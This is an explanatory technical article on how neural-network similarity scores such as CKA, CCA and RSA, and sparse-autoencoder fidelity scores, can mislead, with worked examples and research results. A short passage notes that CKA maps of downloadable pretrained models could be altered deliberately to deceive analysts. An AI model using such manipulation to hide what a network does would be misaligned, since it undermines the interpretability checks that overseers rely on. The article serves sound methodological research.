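# When similarity and fidelity scores for neural network representations mislead

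## What similarity and fidelity scores compute

A similarity score measures how alike the internal states of two neural networks are when both process the same inputs. A fidelity score measures how well an explanation of a network, or a simplified replacement for part of one, matches the original. Researchers have used similarity scores to argue that separately trained networks come to represent the world in the same way, and fidelity scores to rank tools that break a language model's internal states into readable parts. Both kinds of score can mislead in ways that follow from how they are calculated.

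### Representations and their coordinates

A neural network passes each input through a sequence of layers. Each layer is a set of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. A layer with 768 units thus turns a photograph, or a word in a sentence, into a list of 768 activations. Stacking the lists for n inputs gives a table with n rows, one per input, and 768 columns, one per unit. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call this table the representation at that layer and survey more than thirty scores that each compute a single number from two such tables.

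Subtracting one table from the other cell by cell does not work, because units have no fixed order. If someone renumbers the units of a layer and moves their connections with them, the network still computes the same thing. So there is no reason to expect two networks that start training from different random weights to have related quantities in the same column, and they may not even have the same number of columns. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, observe that a dimension in one network has no counterpart in a second network, and still less in a brain recording, so there is no shared coordinate system for correlating them. The final output of a classifier is an exception, because the column for "cat" means the same thing in both networks.

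The rows of the two tables match, so row 17 belongs to the same photograph in both. Every similarity score uses this match in one of two ways, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) distinguishes. Some scores first fit a map that aligns one table's columns with the other's. Others compute how the inputs relate to one another within each network, then compare the two sets of relations.

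In either case, someone has to decide which differences between two tables should not count. A score is invariant to a change if applying the change to a representation leaves the score the same. The mildest such change is reordering the units. Rotation, which here includes reflection, covers reordering as a special case and preserves all distances and angles between inputs. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, and a shift adds the same vector to every row. Invertible linear maps are a broader class than rotations, since they may rotate, stretch and shear the space in any way that another linear map can undo. Klabunde and colleagues stress that the right choice of invariances depends on the representation. Rotation is harmless where the axes are arbitrary, but not in word representations built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark".

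### Five similarity scores

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Table X lists the activations of a layer of two units on four inputs: (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Table Y lists the activations of a second network, which are the same except that the first unit responds three times as strongly: (3,0), (−3,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Every column in both tables averages zero, which most of the scores below require. When a column doesn't, researchers subtract its mean first.

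Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until there are as many pairs as units in the smaller representation. The usual score is the mean of these correlations. In the example, each unit of X correlates perfectly with the corresponding unit of Y, so the score is 1. Stretching an axis doesn't change the score, because the weights can compensate for any invertible linear map. Two later variants weaken this invariance. Singular vector CCA first drops the directions in which activations vary least, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original activations.

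Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came to machine learning from neuroscience. It lists the distances between every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists, usually by rank. The four inputs make six pairs. In X, the two pairs of opposite points are 2 apart and the other four pairs are 1.41 apart. In Y, one opposite pair is 6 apart, the other is 2 apart, and the remaining four are 3.16 apart, so a pair that was among the farthest in X is the closest in Y. The rank correlation is exactly 0. But the analyst chooses the distance, and cosine distance depends only on the angle between two rows. All four points stay on the axes, so the cosine distances are the same in X and Y, and the score is 1. The choice of distance also affects the invariances. With Euclidean distance and a rank correlation, RSA is invariant to rotation, shifts and uniform scaling. With the correlation-based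 distance used in the original neuroscience work, it is not invariant to rotation.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also starts from relations between inputs, but it uses inner products in place of distances. The inner product of two rows is what one gets by multiplying matching entries and adding up, and it is large when two inputs excite the same units strongly. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought this score to neural networks. In its linear form, for tables with centred columns, it is

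CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and XᵀX is the table of inner products between the columns of X. The formula seems to compare units with units, not inputs with inputs, but the two come to the same thing. Kornblith and colleagues use the identity that ‖YᵀX‖² equals the sum obtained by multiplying the two input-by-input tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, cell by cell. The denominator makes the score 1 for identical arrangements.

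In the example, XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √8, or 2.83. YᵀY has 18 and 2 on its diagonal, so its size is √328, or 18.11. YᵀX has 6 and 2 on its diagonal, and their squares add up to 40. CKA is therefore 40 / (2.83 × 18.11), or about 0.78.

Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is in effect the squared version of CCA with each direction weighted by how much the activations vary along it. The score drops from 1 to 0.78 because the two axes carry equal shares of the variation in X, while the first axis carries nine tenths of it in Y. With a stretch of s instead of 3, the score is (s² + 1) / √(2(s⁴ + 1)), which stays above 1/√2, or about 0.71, however large s grows. Even a second network that had almost collapsed onto a single axis would therefore score about 0.71. Linear CKA is invariant to rotation, uniform scaling and shifts, but not to invertible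 linear maps in general.

Procrustes distance belongs with the scores that fit a map. It finds the rotation that brings one table as close as possible to the other and reports the mismatch that remains:

d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

where the starred norm is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY (for the diagonal table of the example, the sum of its entries, 8). That gives 4 + 20 − 16 = 8, so the distance is 2.83. No rotation helps in this case: the whole mismatch comes from two points that sit 2 units too far out. Unlike the other scores, a lower value means more alike, with 0 for a perfect match. The plain version is invariant to rotation only. Researchers who do not want overall size or position to count centre both tables and scale them to size 1 beforehand, and the distance here then becomes 0.46.

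The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the coarsest of the five. For each input, it finds the k closest other inputs in each network, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k. It then averages the results over all inputs. With k = 2, the points on the first axis keep both their neighbours after the stretch. Each point on the second axis keeps only one, because its opposite has moved into the top two, so the score is 0.75. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure with k = 10 on about a thousand inputs. To compare image models with language models, they treated a picture and its caption as the same input. They preferred the measure to CKA because CKA includes every pair of inputs, and the exact similarity between unrelated things (their example is an orange and Bill Gates) may not matter much. They also show that CKA reduces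 to the nearest-neighbour score when its sum includes only pairs that are close neighbours in both networks and counts each such pair equally.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that any change that keeps the neighbour lists intact leaves this score the same. Such changes include rotation, uniform scaling and many kinds of nonlinear bending. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far away they are. It also cites a result for the strictest version of the test, in which two networks must agree on neighbours at every value of k. If they do, and no two distances from the same input are equal, they also agree on whether any input A is closer to B or to C.

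| Score | What it compares | Changes that leave it the same | X against Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Best-correlated weighted sums of units | Any invertible linear map, shifts | 1 |
| RSA | Rank order of distances between inputs | Depends on the distance; for Euclidean: rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 0 (Euclidean), 1 (cosine) |
| Linear CKA | Inner products between inputs | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.78 |
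| Procrustes distance | Positions after the best rotation | Rotation; also scaling and shifts if both tables are first standardised | 2.83, or 0.46 standardised |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Identity of the k closest inputs | Anything that preserves the neighbour lists | 0.75 (k = 2) |

These scores measure different properties of X and Y, so no single value is the correct one. A CCA of 1 means that linear readouts can extract the same information from X and Y. An RSA of 0 means that the order of the distances in Y is unrelated to the order in X. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* argues more generally that a score's invariances amount to an assumption about what kind of predictor will later use the representation.

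### The case against invariance to every linear map

Up to 2019 the leading scores for neural networks came from the CCA family, and there was a reasonable argument for them. The next layer of a network first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If an invertible linear map A changes the activations from X to XA, replacing W with A⁻¹W undoes the change and keeps the network's output the same. On this view, applying A should not change the score. Klabunde and colleagues trace the argument to Raghu and others in 2017.

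Kornblith and colleagues replied with a short theorem. Suppose that the representations X and Y are tables with n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per unit. Suppose also that p is at least as large as n and that the rows of each table are linearly independent (no row is a weighted sum of the others). Then any score that is invariant to every invertible linear map must give X and Y the same value when each is compared with a third representation Z. The proof adds p − n rows to X, perpendicular to the existing ones, to make a square, invertible table X′, and extends Y to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and XA = Y, so replacing X with Y leaves the score unchanged.

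For example, with two inputs and two units, let X have the rows (1,0) and (0,1). Then for any Y whose two rows are not multiples of each other, the map that turns X into Y is Y itself. A trained layer and a layer of random weights would therefore get identical scores against any other representation. Once there are as many units as inputs, the score carries no information about the network. (Centring the columns removes one dimension, so for centred tables the problem begins at n − 1 units for n inputs.) Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time, had layers with more units than the training set had examples.

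More inputs would fix that problem where they are available, so the argument needs more than the theorem. Its second half is about training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a representation changes how the network learns from it. Kornblith and colleagues add that the directions of largest variation tend to agree between networks trained from different random starts. A CCA-type score is the same for two networks that match only in these directions as for two that match only in the directions of smallest variation.

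They backed this up by training ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random weights and finding, for each layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another. The right answer seems clear, since it should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA picked that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a score based on linear regression, 15.1% for the best version of singular vector CCA and 1.4% for the mean CCA correlation. The results were much closer on Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. With 75,804 words and word pieces as inputs, all the scores did far better than chance, and at one of the four points they measured within each layer, a CCA score found the right match 95.3% of the time and linear CKA 86.0%.

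So the argument is decisive against CCA for wide layers and few inputs, and only suggestive elsewhere. In practice, it persuaded the field. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, describe linear CKA as the measure the machine learning community preferred in the years that followed, partly because Kornblith and colleagues had found little benefit in the more complex nonlinear versions.

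### Scores for explanations

An explanation of a network has a target, the particular activations or behaviour it is meant to describe, whereas a comparison of two networks treats neither as the standard for the other. A fidelity score measures how much of the target the explanation reproduces. Explanations range from a sentence in English to a list of the input words that mattered most, but much of the recent work on fidelity scores concerns one tool.

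A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to approximate the activations of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The directions are called features and the list is called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. An encoder turns the activations x of one input into feature strengths h = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then computes an approximation x̂ = W_d h + b_d, in which each column of W_d is one feature. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a constant times the sum of the feature strengths. The second term pushes most strengths to zero; some newer designs instead keep only the k strongest features. The dictionary usually has many more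 features than x has dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) attributes this to a widely held hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features, and earlier work had found that the most interpretable autoencoders had 20 to 200 features active at a time.

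A raw error is hard to read on its own. Whether a squared error of 0.5 is large depends on how big the activations were to begin with. Most fidelity scores for sparse autoencoders therefore place the result between two reference points:

ratio score = (value − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the original network's performance, and the floor is the performance of a deliberately bad substitute. A score of 1 means the explanation does as well as the original, 0 means it does no better than the substitute, and a negative score means it does worse than the substitute.

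Loss recovered is a ratio score for behaviour. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is lower the more probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) spells out the procedure. The researchers run the model on 1,000 text sequences, each 128 tokens long, that the autoencoder did not see in training, and they record the loss. They run it again with the activations at one layer replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction, leaving the rest of the model to carry on from there. In a third run they replace the same activations with zeros. This last step is an ablation, the general name for replacing part of a network's activity with zeros, an average or values from other inputs to see what depends on it. The three losses are the value, the ceiling and the floor:

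loss recovered = (loss with reconstruction − loss with ablation) / (original loss − loss with ablation)

Suppose the original loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 11 and the loss with the reconstruction is 5. Then loss recovered is (5 − 11) / (3 − 11), or 0.75. Both differences are negative because the loss with zeros is the highest of the three, and the signs cancel.

Papers arrange the formula differently. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the loss that the reconstruction adds by the loss that zeroing adds, then subtracts the result from one. The two versions are algebraically equivalent, so the same numbers give 1 − 2/8, again 0.75.

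Explained variance applies the same idea to the activations themselves. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports it alongside loss recovered and defines it as one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. This is also a ratio score. The value is the reconstruction error, the floor is the error of an explanation that always predicts the mean activation (the variance), and the ceiling is an error of zero. The general form then gives (error − variance) / (0 − variance), which equals 1 − error/variance.

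Suppose an explanation of the stretched table Y from the earlier example reproduces the first unit perfectly and always predicts 0 for the second. The squared errors add up to 2. Predicting the mean, (0,0), would give squared errors totaling 20, so explained variance is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. As with linear CKA, a direction counts in proportion to how much the activations vary along it. The loss recovered score instead weights errors by how much the later layers' predictions depend on what the reconstruction got wrong, so an error in a direction of small variation can lower loss recovered a lot while barely lowering explained variance.

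## Moving a few data points changes CKA but not the network's answers

Linear CKA multiplies inner products together, so inputs with very large activations count for far more than the rest. Davari and colleagues (ICLR 2023) worked out how far this can distort the score. They copied a table of activations and shifted some of the copy's rows by the same distance in the same direction. CKA between the original and the copy can then fall almost to zero, even when the later layers of the network would treat both tables alike.

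### The subset-translation theorem

Let X be a centred table with n rows. Choose a fraction ρ of the rows, add c·v to each of them, and call the result Y. Here v is a direction (a vector of length 1) and c is a distance. As c grows, linear CKA between X and Y approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² × √PR

where m is the mean of the chosen rows before the shift, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of a row of X, and PR is a measure of dimension called the participation ratio. Davari and colleagues state the result for the rows that stay put, then prove that either group gives the same value.

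The first factor depends only on the share of rows that move. It is 1 when half of them move, 1/9 when a tenth of them move, and roughly 1/n when a single row moves. The second factor is small when the chosen rows average nearly zero, as a large random selection from a centred table does. It is larger when they lie together on one side of zero, as the rows for images of one class might.

The participation ratio estimates the number of directions along which the activations vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the table's principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them), then PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …). Ten equal variances give 10, and one variance much larger than the others gives a value near 1. Researchers have long observed that this number is far smaller in trained networks than the number of units. The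 formula does not include the direction v.

The proof follows what the shift does to the table of inner products between inputs. After centring, each shifted row sits at x + c(1 − ρ)v and each remaining row at x − cρv. The inner product of two rows therefore contains a term in c², and everything else in it grows at most in proportion to c. For large c the whole input-by-input table YYᵀ approaches c²aaᵀ, where a is a list with the entry 1 − ρ for every shifted input and −ρ for every other. That table records which inputs moved and nothing more. The factor c² cancels between the numerator and denominator of CKA, which leaves

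‖Xᵀa‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖a‖²)

The numerator equals n²ρ²‖m‖², because the rows of a centred table sum to zero. In the denominator, ‖a‖² is nρ(1 − ρ) and ‖XXᵀ‖ is n · E‖x‖² / √PR. Dividing gives the formula above.

We can check this with the four-point table X from the previous section. Suppose the point (1,0) moves very far away while the other three points stay fixed. Then ρ is 1/4, both squared lengths are 1, and the participation ratio is 2, so CKA tends to √2/3, or about 0.47.

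### One outlier among ten thousand inputs

The result is much more extreme for larger tables. Suppose we move only one of 10,000 inputs, and its activations had a typical length. The mean m is then just that row, so the second factor is 1. With a participation ratio of 25, the limit is 1/9,999 × 1 × 5, or about 0.0005. The two tables are almost completely dissimilar by this score, although they agree on 9,999 of 10,000 rows. With 100,000 inputs, the limit is ten times lower.

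The limit describes an outlier moved infinitely far, but the same algebra gives the score at any finite distance if the shift is perpendicular to all the data. In the example, CKA is 0.999 when the outlier has moved by 10 times the typical length of a row, about 0.70 at 45 times, and 0.20 at 100 times. A merely unusual input therefore has little effect on CKA in a table of this size. The theorem matters in practice when a few activations can be tens or hundreds of times larger than the rest.

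A much shorter shift is enough when a whole group of inputs moves, and Davari and colleagues add a corollary about classification for this case. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Suppose one group of inputs lies above the threshold and the other below. If the upper group moves by cv, where v is perpendicular to w, then ⟨w, x + cv⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩ + c⟨w, v⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩. Every input stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it, so the same classifier separates the groups with the same margins before and after the shift. CKA still falls to the same limit as for a shift in any other direction.

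The shift also has no effect on the next layer of a network if all that layer's weight vectors are perpendicular to v. If the last hidden layer has 512 units and the output layer has ten, the ten weight vectors span at most ten dimensions, which leaves at least 502 dimensions perpendicular to them. Between two hidden layers of equal width there may be no such direction, and a large shift would then change the computation in later layers.

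### Shifted cubes and shifted classes

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a unit cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from an identical cube centred 1.1 units away, so that a flat boundary could separate the two. Then they moved the second cube in a random direction, which left all distances within each cube unchanged. CKA still fell to roughly 0.2 after a shift of 10 units, which is less than the distance of about 13 units between two random points in the same cube. Larger shifts brought it below 0.2, and the theorem predicts a limit of about 0.11 for this arrangement.

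The second test used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers recorded the last layer's activations before the output for 10,000 training images and fitted a linear classifier, which sorted about 91% of the images correctly. They then moved one whole class at a time in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA quickly fell to 0, although the classifier got more than 90% of the images right both before and after the move. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only at what Davari and colleagues call relatively high distances, on a scale that ran to 5,000 units, which fits the calculation above.

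These tests isolate the problem well because the classifier stays fixed. They do not show that training produces such shifts, since the researchers made the shifts by hand.

### Networks retrained to produce chosen CKA maps

A CKA map is a grid of scores for every pair of layers in a network, and researchers often use it to infer how the network is organised. Davari and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network to produce maps of their choosing. The training objective penalised both departures from the original network's outputs and differences between the current map and the target. Whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far, the procedure reduced the weight of the map penalty. They ran it once for linear CKA and once for CKA with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the inner product with a similarity that decreases with distance.

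| Target for the map | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layer alike | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers alike | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers different | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Other maps resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and the networks that produced them had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, the networks retrained for linear CKA averaged between 65.5% and 66.0% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the original. Making a small vision transformer's similarity high everywhere lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points, but making all its blocks dissimilar lowered it by 3.5 points (from 88.7% to 85.2%).

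When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network with all layers alike, they found that part of one class had moved far away from everything else. Training had produced a subset translation, although the procedure didn't specify the use of outliers.

This experiment needs more careful interpretation than the one with shifted classes, because retraining changed the weights and therefore the activations, so a change in the CKA score is not an error. The result is evidence against using the look of a CKA map to infer how a network works or how well it performs. Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that two networks compute the same function, although the penalty on changed outputs and the results on corrupted images make a large hidden difference less likely.

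CKA can also be high when one would expect it to be low. Davari and colleagues compared three networks: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels for the same images, and one with untrained random weights. The early layers of the normal network had high CKA with those of each of the other two, whether or not the networks started from the same random weights. Yet the filters in those layers looked entirely different, and linear classifiers trained on the early activations showed that the activations were not equally useful for recognising the images. The theorem does not explain this result. Early layers are still close to the image itself, which may be enough to make them arrange the inputs similarly. The chance baseline, which is the score two unrelated tables would get, also matters here.

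### The block structure in large networks

Dominant inputs had already misled researchers in unmanipulated networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported that the CKA maps of very wide or deep image networks contain a large bright block, where many consecutive layers all score as highly similar to one another. Small networks had no such block unless the training set was also small. The natural interpretation was that the layers in the block do much the same thing. This had some support, because removing certain of these layers hardly affected performance.

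The paper traced the block to the first principal component of the activations. Within the block, this component explained most of the variance and passed from layer to layer almost unchanged. Removing it made the block largely disappear. But the component differed greatly between networks that started from different random weights, which would be surprising if it reflected something important about the images.

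Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, explained both observations. They measured how far each test image lay along the first component and found a small group with values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in an identical network trained from another random start. On medical images of tissue, the dominant images shared features such as a clear pink background.

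Nguyen and colleagues then recomputed the maps without the 10% most dominant images, and the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. They also made images filled entirely with the colour of a dominant image's top-left pixel, and these produced even larger activations than the originals.

The theorem's algebra, applied in reverse, explains the bright square. When the same few inputs lie far out in both tables, both input-by-input tables approach multiples of aaᵀ, and CKA approaches 1 however the remaining inputs are arranged. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, construct an example with two clusters very far apart. Shuffling points within one cluster destroys its internal arrangement, but CKA between the original and the shuffled table still tends to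 1.

So the block was real in the sense that those layers preserved a strong response to a background colour, but it gave no good evidence about how they represented the other 90% or more of the images. Good performance didn't depend on the block either. Nguyen and colleagues removed it without lowering accuracy by penalising networks during training whenever the first component of a layer explained more than 20% of the variance. Davari and colleagues later gave wide networks the CKA maps of a thin one, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

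### Large activations in language models

The early experiments used image networks that are small by current standards, but language models also have extreme activations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them mainly at the start of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They occur in a few fixed units, persist through the middle layers and shrink in the final layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B and OLMo. In the models with large middle-layer activations, one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance there. CKA between two such layers depends mostly on whether these few components match.

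*LastOPD* (2026), a paper about training a student language model on a teacher's internal states, includes a simple check of how much its CKA scores depend on the units with the largest activations. It maps CKA between all student and teacher layers on 200 texts, then repeats the map without the 1% of units that have the largest average activations in each model. In each of the five models it used, the largest unit's average activation was between 32 and 83 times the median unit's. Two models of the same lineage shared 93% of their top units, so a comparison between related models is especially likely to pick up a match between large units.

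A few directions can also dominate CKA without outlying inputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can by itself drive linear CKA to zero. Copying one unit many times has the same effect on the score as stretching its axis. Stretching could not push CKA below 0.71 in the earlier two-unit example, but for a layer with p uncorrelated units of equal variance the minimum is 1/√p, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. The next layer could divide the unit's original weights among the copies and compute exactly what it did before. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar drop when one of two otherwise identical representations gains a lot of irrelevant noise.

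### The case for keeping CKA

Davari and colleagues write that they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA itself or on the work that used it. They concede that some of the shifts they study may not occur in many applications. Their warning is strongest for models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as pretrained models that anyone can download. In that setting, someone could also alter a CKA map deliberately. They presented a version of the work at a workshop on machine learning safety, under the title *Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*.

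CKA has a better record on networks that researchers train themselves under the same conditions, where Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test still supports it. CKA can also agree with other measures on data where a few components are strong. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared activity across brain regions with both CKA and RSA. CKA gave relatively more weight to a higher visual region and less to early visual areas, as expected from a score that emphasises dominant components. But the two scores correlated at 0.91 across regions, and both recovered the same main pathways.

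Another, more basic defence of CKA is that it scores the arrangement of the inputs, and moving a whole class far from the others changes that arrangement. This defence doesn't extend to the single-outlier example, where hardly anyone would call the two tables dissimilar. Whether moving a class should count as a difference depends on the question. It matters to someone asking which classes a network places close together, but not to someone asking whether one fixed linear classifier works on both tables. CKA can also err in the other direction, by missing changes in low-variance directions that a classifier uses.

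### Kernels, neighbours and rankings as repairs

The most obvious fix is a kernel that gives distant inputs less influence. In the two-cube test, RBF CKA fell much like linear CKA at the usual settings. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) cites a theorem that explains why. RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as the kernel's bandwidth (the distance over which similarity fades) grows. A narrow bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance withstood the shift in Davari and colleagues' test, but they found that such a narrow kernel carries much less information in general. A small bandwidth still failed in Islam and colleagues' version of the test. Nguyen and colleagues found that every kernel they tried was sensitive to dominant images, though the linear one produced the strongest blocks.

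Islam and colleagues propose manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA) instead. For each input, MKA keeps only the k nearest neighbours and gives each a weight that shrinks the farther it lies beyond the nearest one. It scales the weights to the same total for every input, then compares the two tables of weights, which have one row per input, with a formula like that of CKA. Because the totals are equal, an outlier's row can't outweigh the others. The name comes from the idea that data with many dimensions often lie near a lower-dimensional curved surface, called a manifold, which links between close neighbours can approximate.

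In the test with two separating clouds of points, MKA levelled off at a higher value as the gap widened, while CKA declined. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, the block structure was much weaker under MKA and vanished in the later layers. Islam and colleagues then ran a public benchmark of six tests, which include ranking pairs of models by how much their outputs differ and detecting models trained on corrupted labels. MKA had the best average rank on image models. Ordinary CKA clearly did best on language models, and the scores that use close neighbours performed about equally on graph data. A simpler variant, CKA restricted to nearest neighbours, often did as well as MKA. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from ignoring distant pairs, while MKA's more elaborate weights mainly make the score more stable when k changes.

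Ignoring distant pairs can hide changes in how clusters are arranged, which Soares and colleagues illustrate with three tight clusters. If the third cluster moves as a whole from near the first to near the second, every point keeps its nearest neighbours, and the mutual nearest-neighbour score stays at 1. MKA would not change either, provided k is smaller than the cluster, because all distances within clusters remain the same.

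Their proposal uses rankings at every distance. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of triplets for which both networks agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C. The quadruplet version compares the distance from A to B with the distance from C to D. Moving an input can only affect comparisons that include it, so we can calculate the worst case in advance. If one input in 10,000 moves, at least 99.97% of triplets contain only unmoved inputs, so TSI between the original and the altered table cannot fall below 0.9997. CKA tends to 0.0005 in the same situation.

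Soares and colleagues tested this by displacing 2% of the points in two tables, one with 1,000 artificial points and one with a vision transformer's activations on 10,000 images. As the displacement grew, CKA fell to nearly zero, but TSI stayed close to its guaranteed minimum, about 0.94 for the smaller table. The mutual nearest-neighbour score also fell to nearly zero, even though it is a local measure. Its standard implementation defines "near" by the dot product, so a single huge vector can become a neighbour of a large share of the data and push out the true neighbours. With Euclidean distance, the score remained near 1.

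The guarantee weakens as more inputs move. If one class out of ten moves, at least 73% of triplets remain unaffected, but if half of the inputs move, the figure is only about 12.5%. Ranking scores therefore almost completely solve the problem of outliers, but a large shifted group can still lower them. Davari and colleagues recommend computing several scores and relating each to the kind of similarity it measures. Comparing CKA with TSI is one way to do this with little extra work. If CKA is far lower or higher than expected from the rankings, the next step is to look for a small set of inputs with very large activations and recompute CKA without them.

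## Similarity scores tested against what networks do

Shifting a class of inputs, or retraining a network to produce a chosen CKA map, changes the score without changing the network's answers. A score can also stay the same while a network loses an ability. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed a way to check for both errors in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They test a score's sensitivity, which is whether it responds to changes that alter what a network can do, and its specificity, which is whether it ignores changes that don't.

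### Random starts and deleted components

Ding and colleagues began with two simple checks on BERT, a 2018 language model whose standard version has 12 layers of 768 units. Copies of a network that differ only in their random starting weights usually make similar predictions, so a specific score should rate their corresponding layers as similar. Projection-weighted CCA failed this check because it rated layer 7 of one copy as farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, rating the second copy's layer 7 as closer than the first network's own layers 4 and 10. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

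To check sensitivity, the researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe on what was left. The probe was a simple classifier that used the activations to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The researchers counted a deletion as detected once the full and reduced layers scored as less similar than two networks trained from different random starts. Projection-weighted CCA reached that point after about 55% of the components were gone, and CKA only after 97%. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% on the full layer to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

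### A label on a low-variance axis

A layer with two units shows why CKA reacts so late. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second, the two axes are independent, and the label is "yes" whenever the second coordinate is positive. A probe can read this label perfectly. If we delete the second axis, no information about the label remains and the probe falls to chance. But CKA between the original and the reduced layer is

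100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 100/√10,001 ≈ 0.99995

If we delete the first axis instead, the probe still gets every input right, but CKA falls to 1/√10,001, or about 0.01. The score was almost perfect for the deletion that removed all the information about this label.

This happens because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, while Procrustes distance weights it by the variance itself. With both tables scaled to size 1, the squared Procrustes distance after deleting the second axis is 2 − 2 × 10/√101, or about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2. Projection-weighted CCA uses standard deviations, so the two correlations get weights of 10 and 1. If we count the missing axis as a correlation of zero, the score is 10/11, or 0.91. The table lists these losses of similarity, each as a share of the score's full range, beside the results for BERT.

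| Score | Loss of similarity in the example | BERT components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.09 | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance (squared) | 0.005 | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 0.00005 | 97% | 63% |

Giving every direction equal weight would lower CKA in the example to 0.71, but it would also amplify directions that contain only noise. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is why CCA exaggerates the effect of random starts, which add noise mainly to the unimportant components. Variance alone doesn't show which small directions matter. Procrustes distance is a compromise, but *Contravariance Theory* proves that a linear CKA very close to 1 guarantees a low Procrustes error, so a label that lies in directions with 1% of the variance barely affects either score.

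### Rank correlations with behaviour

Both checks rely on intuitions about which representations ought to be similar, so Ding and colleagues turned them into a measurement. They collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as depth or random start, and use the one with the highest accuracy on a chosen task as the reference. They then use the score to compute every other representation's distance from the reference, and they also compute the difference in accuracy. The rank correlation between distances and accuracy differences is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a larger difference in accuracy, and near 0 if the two are unrelated.

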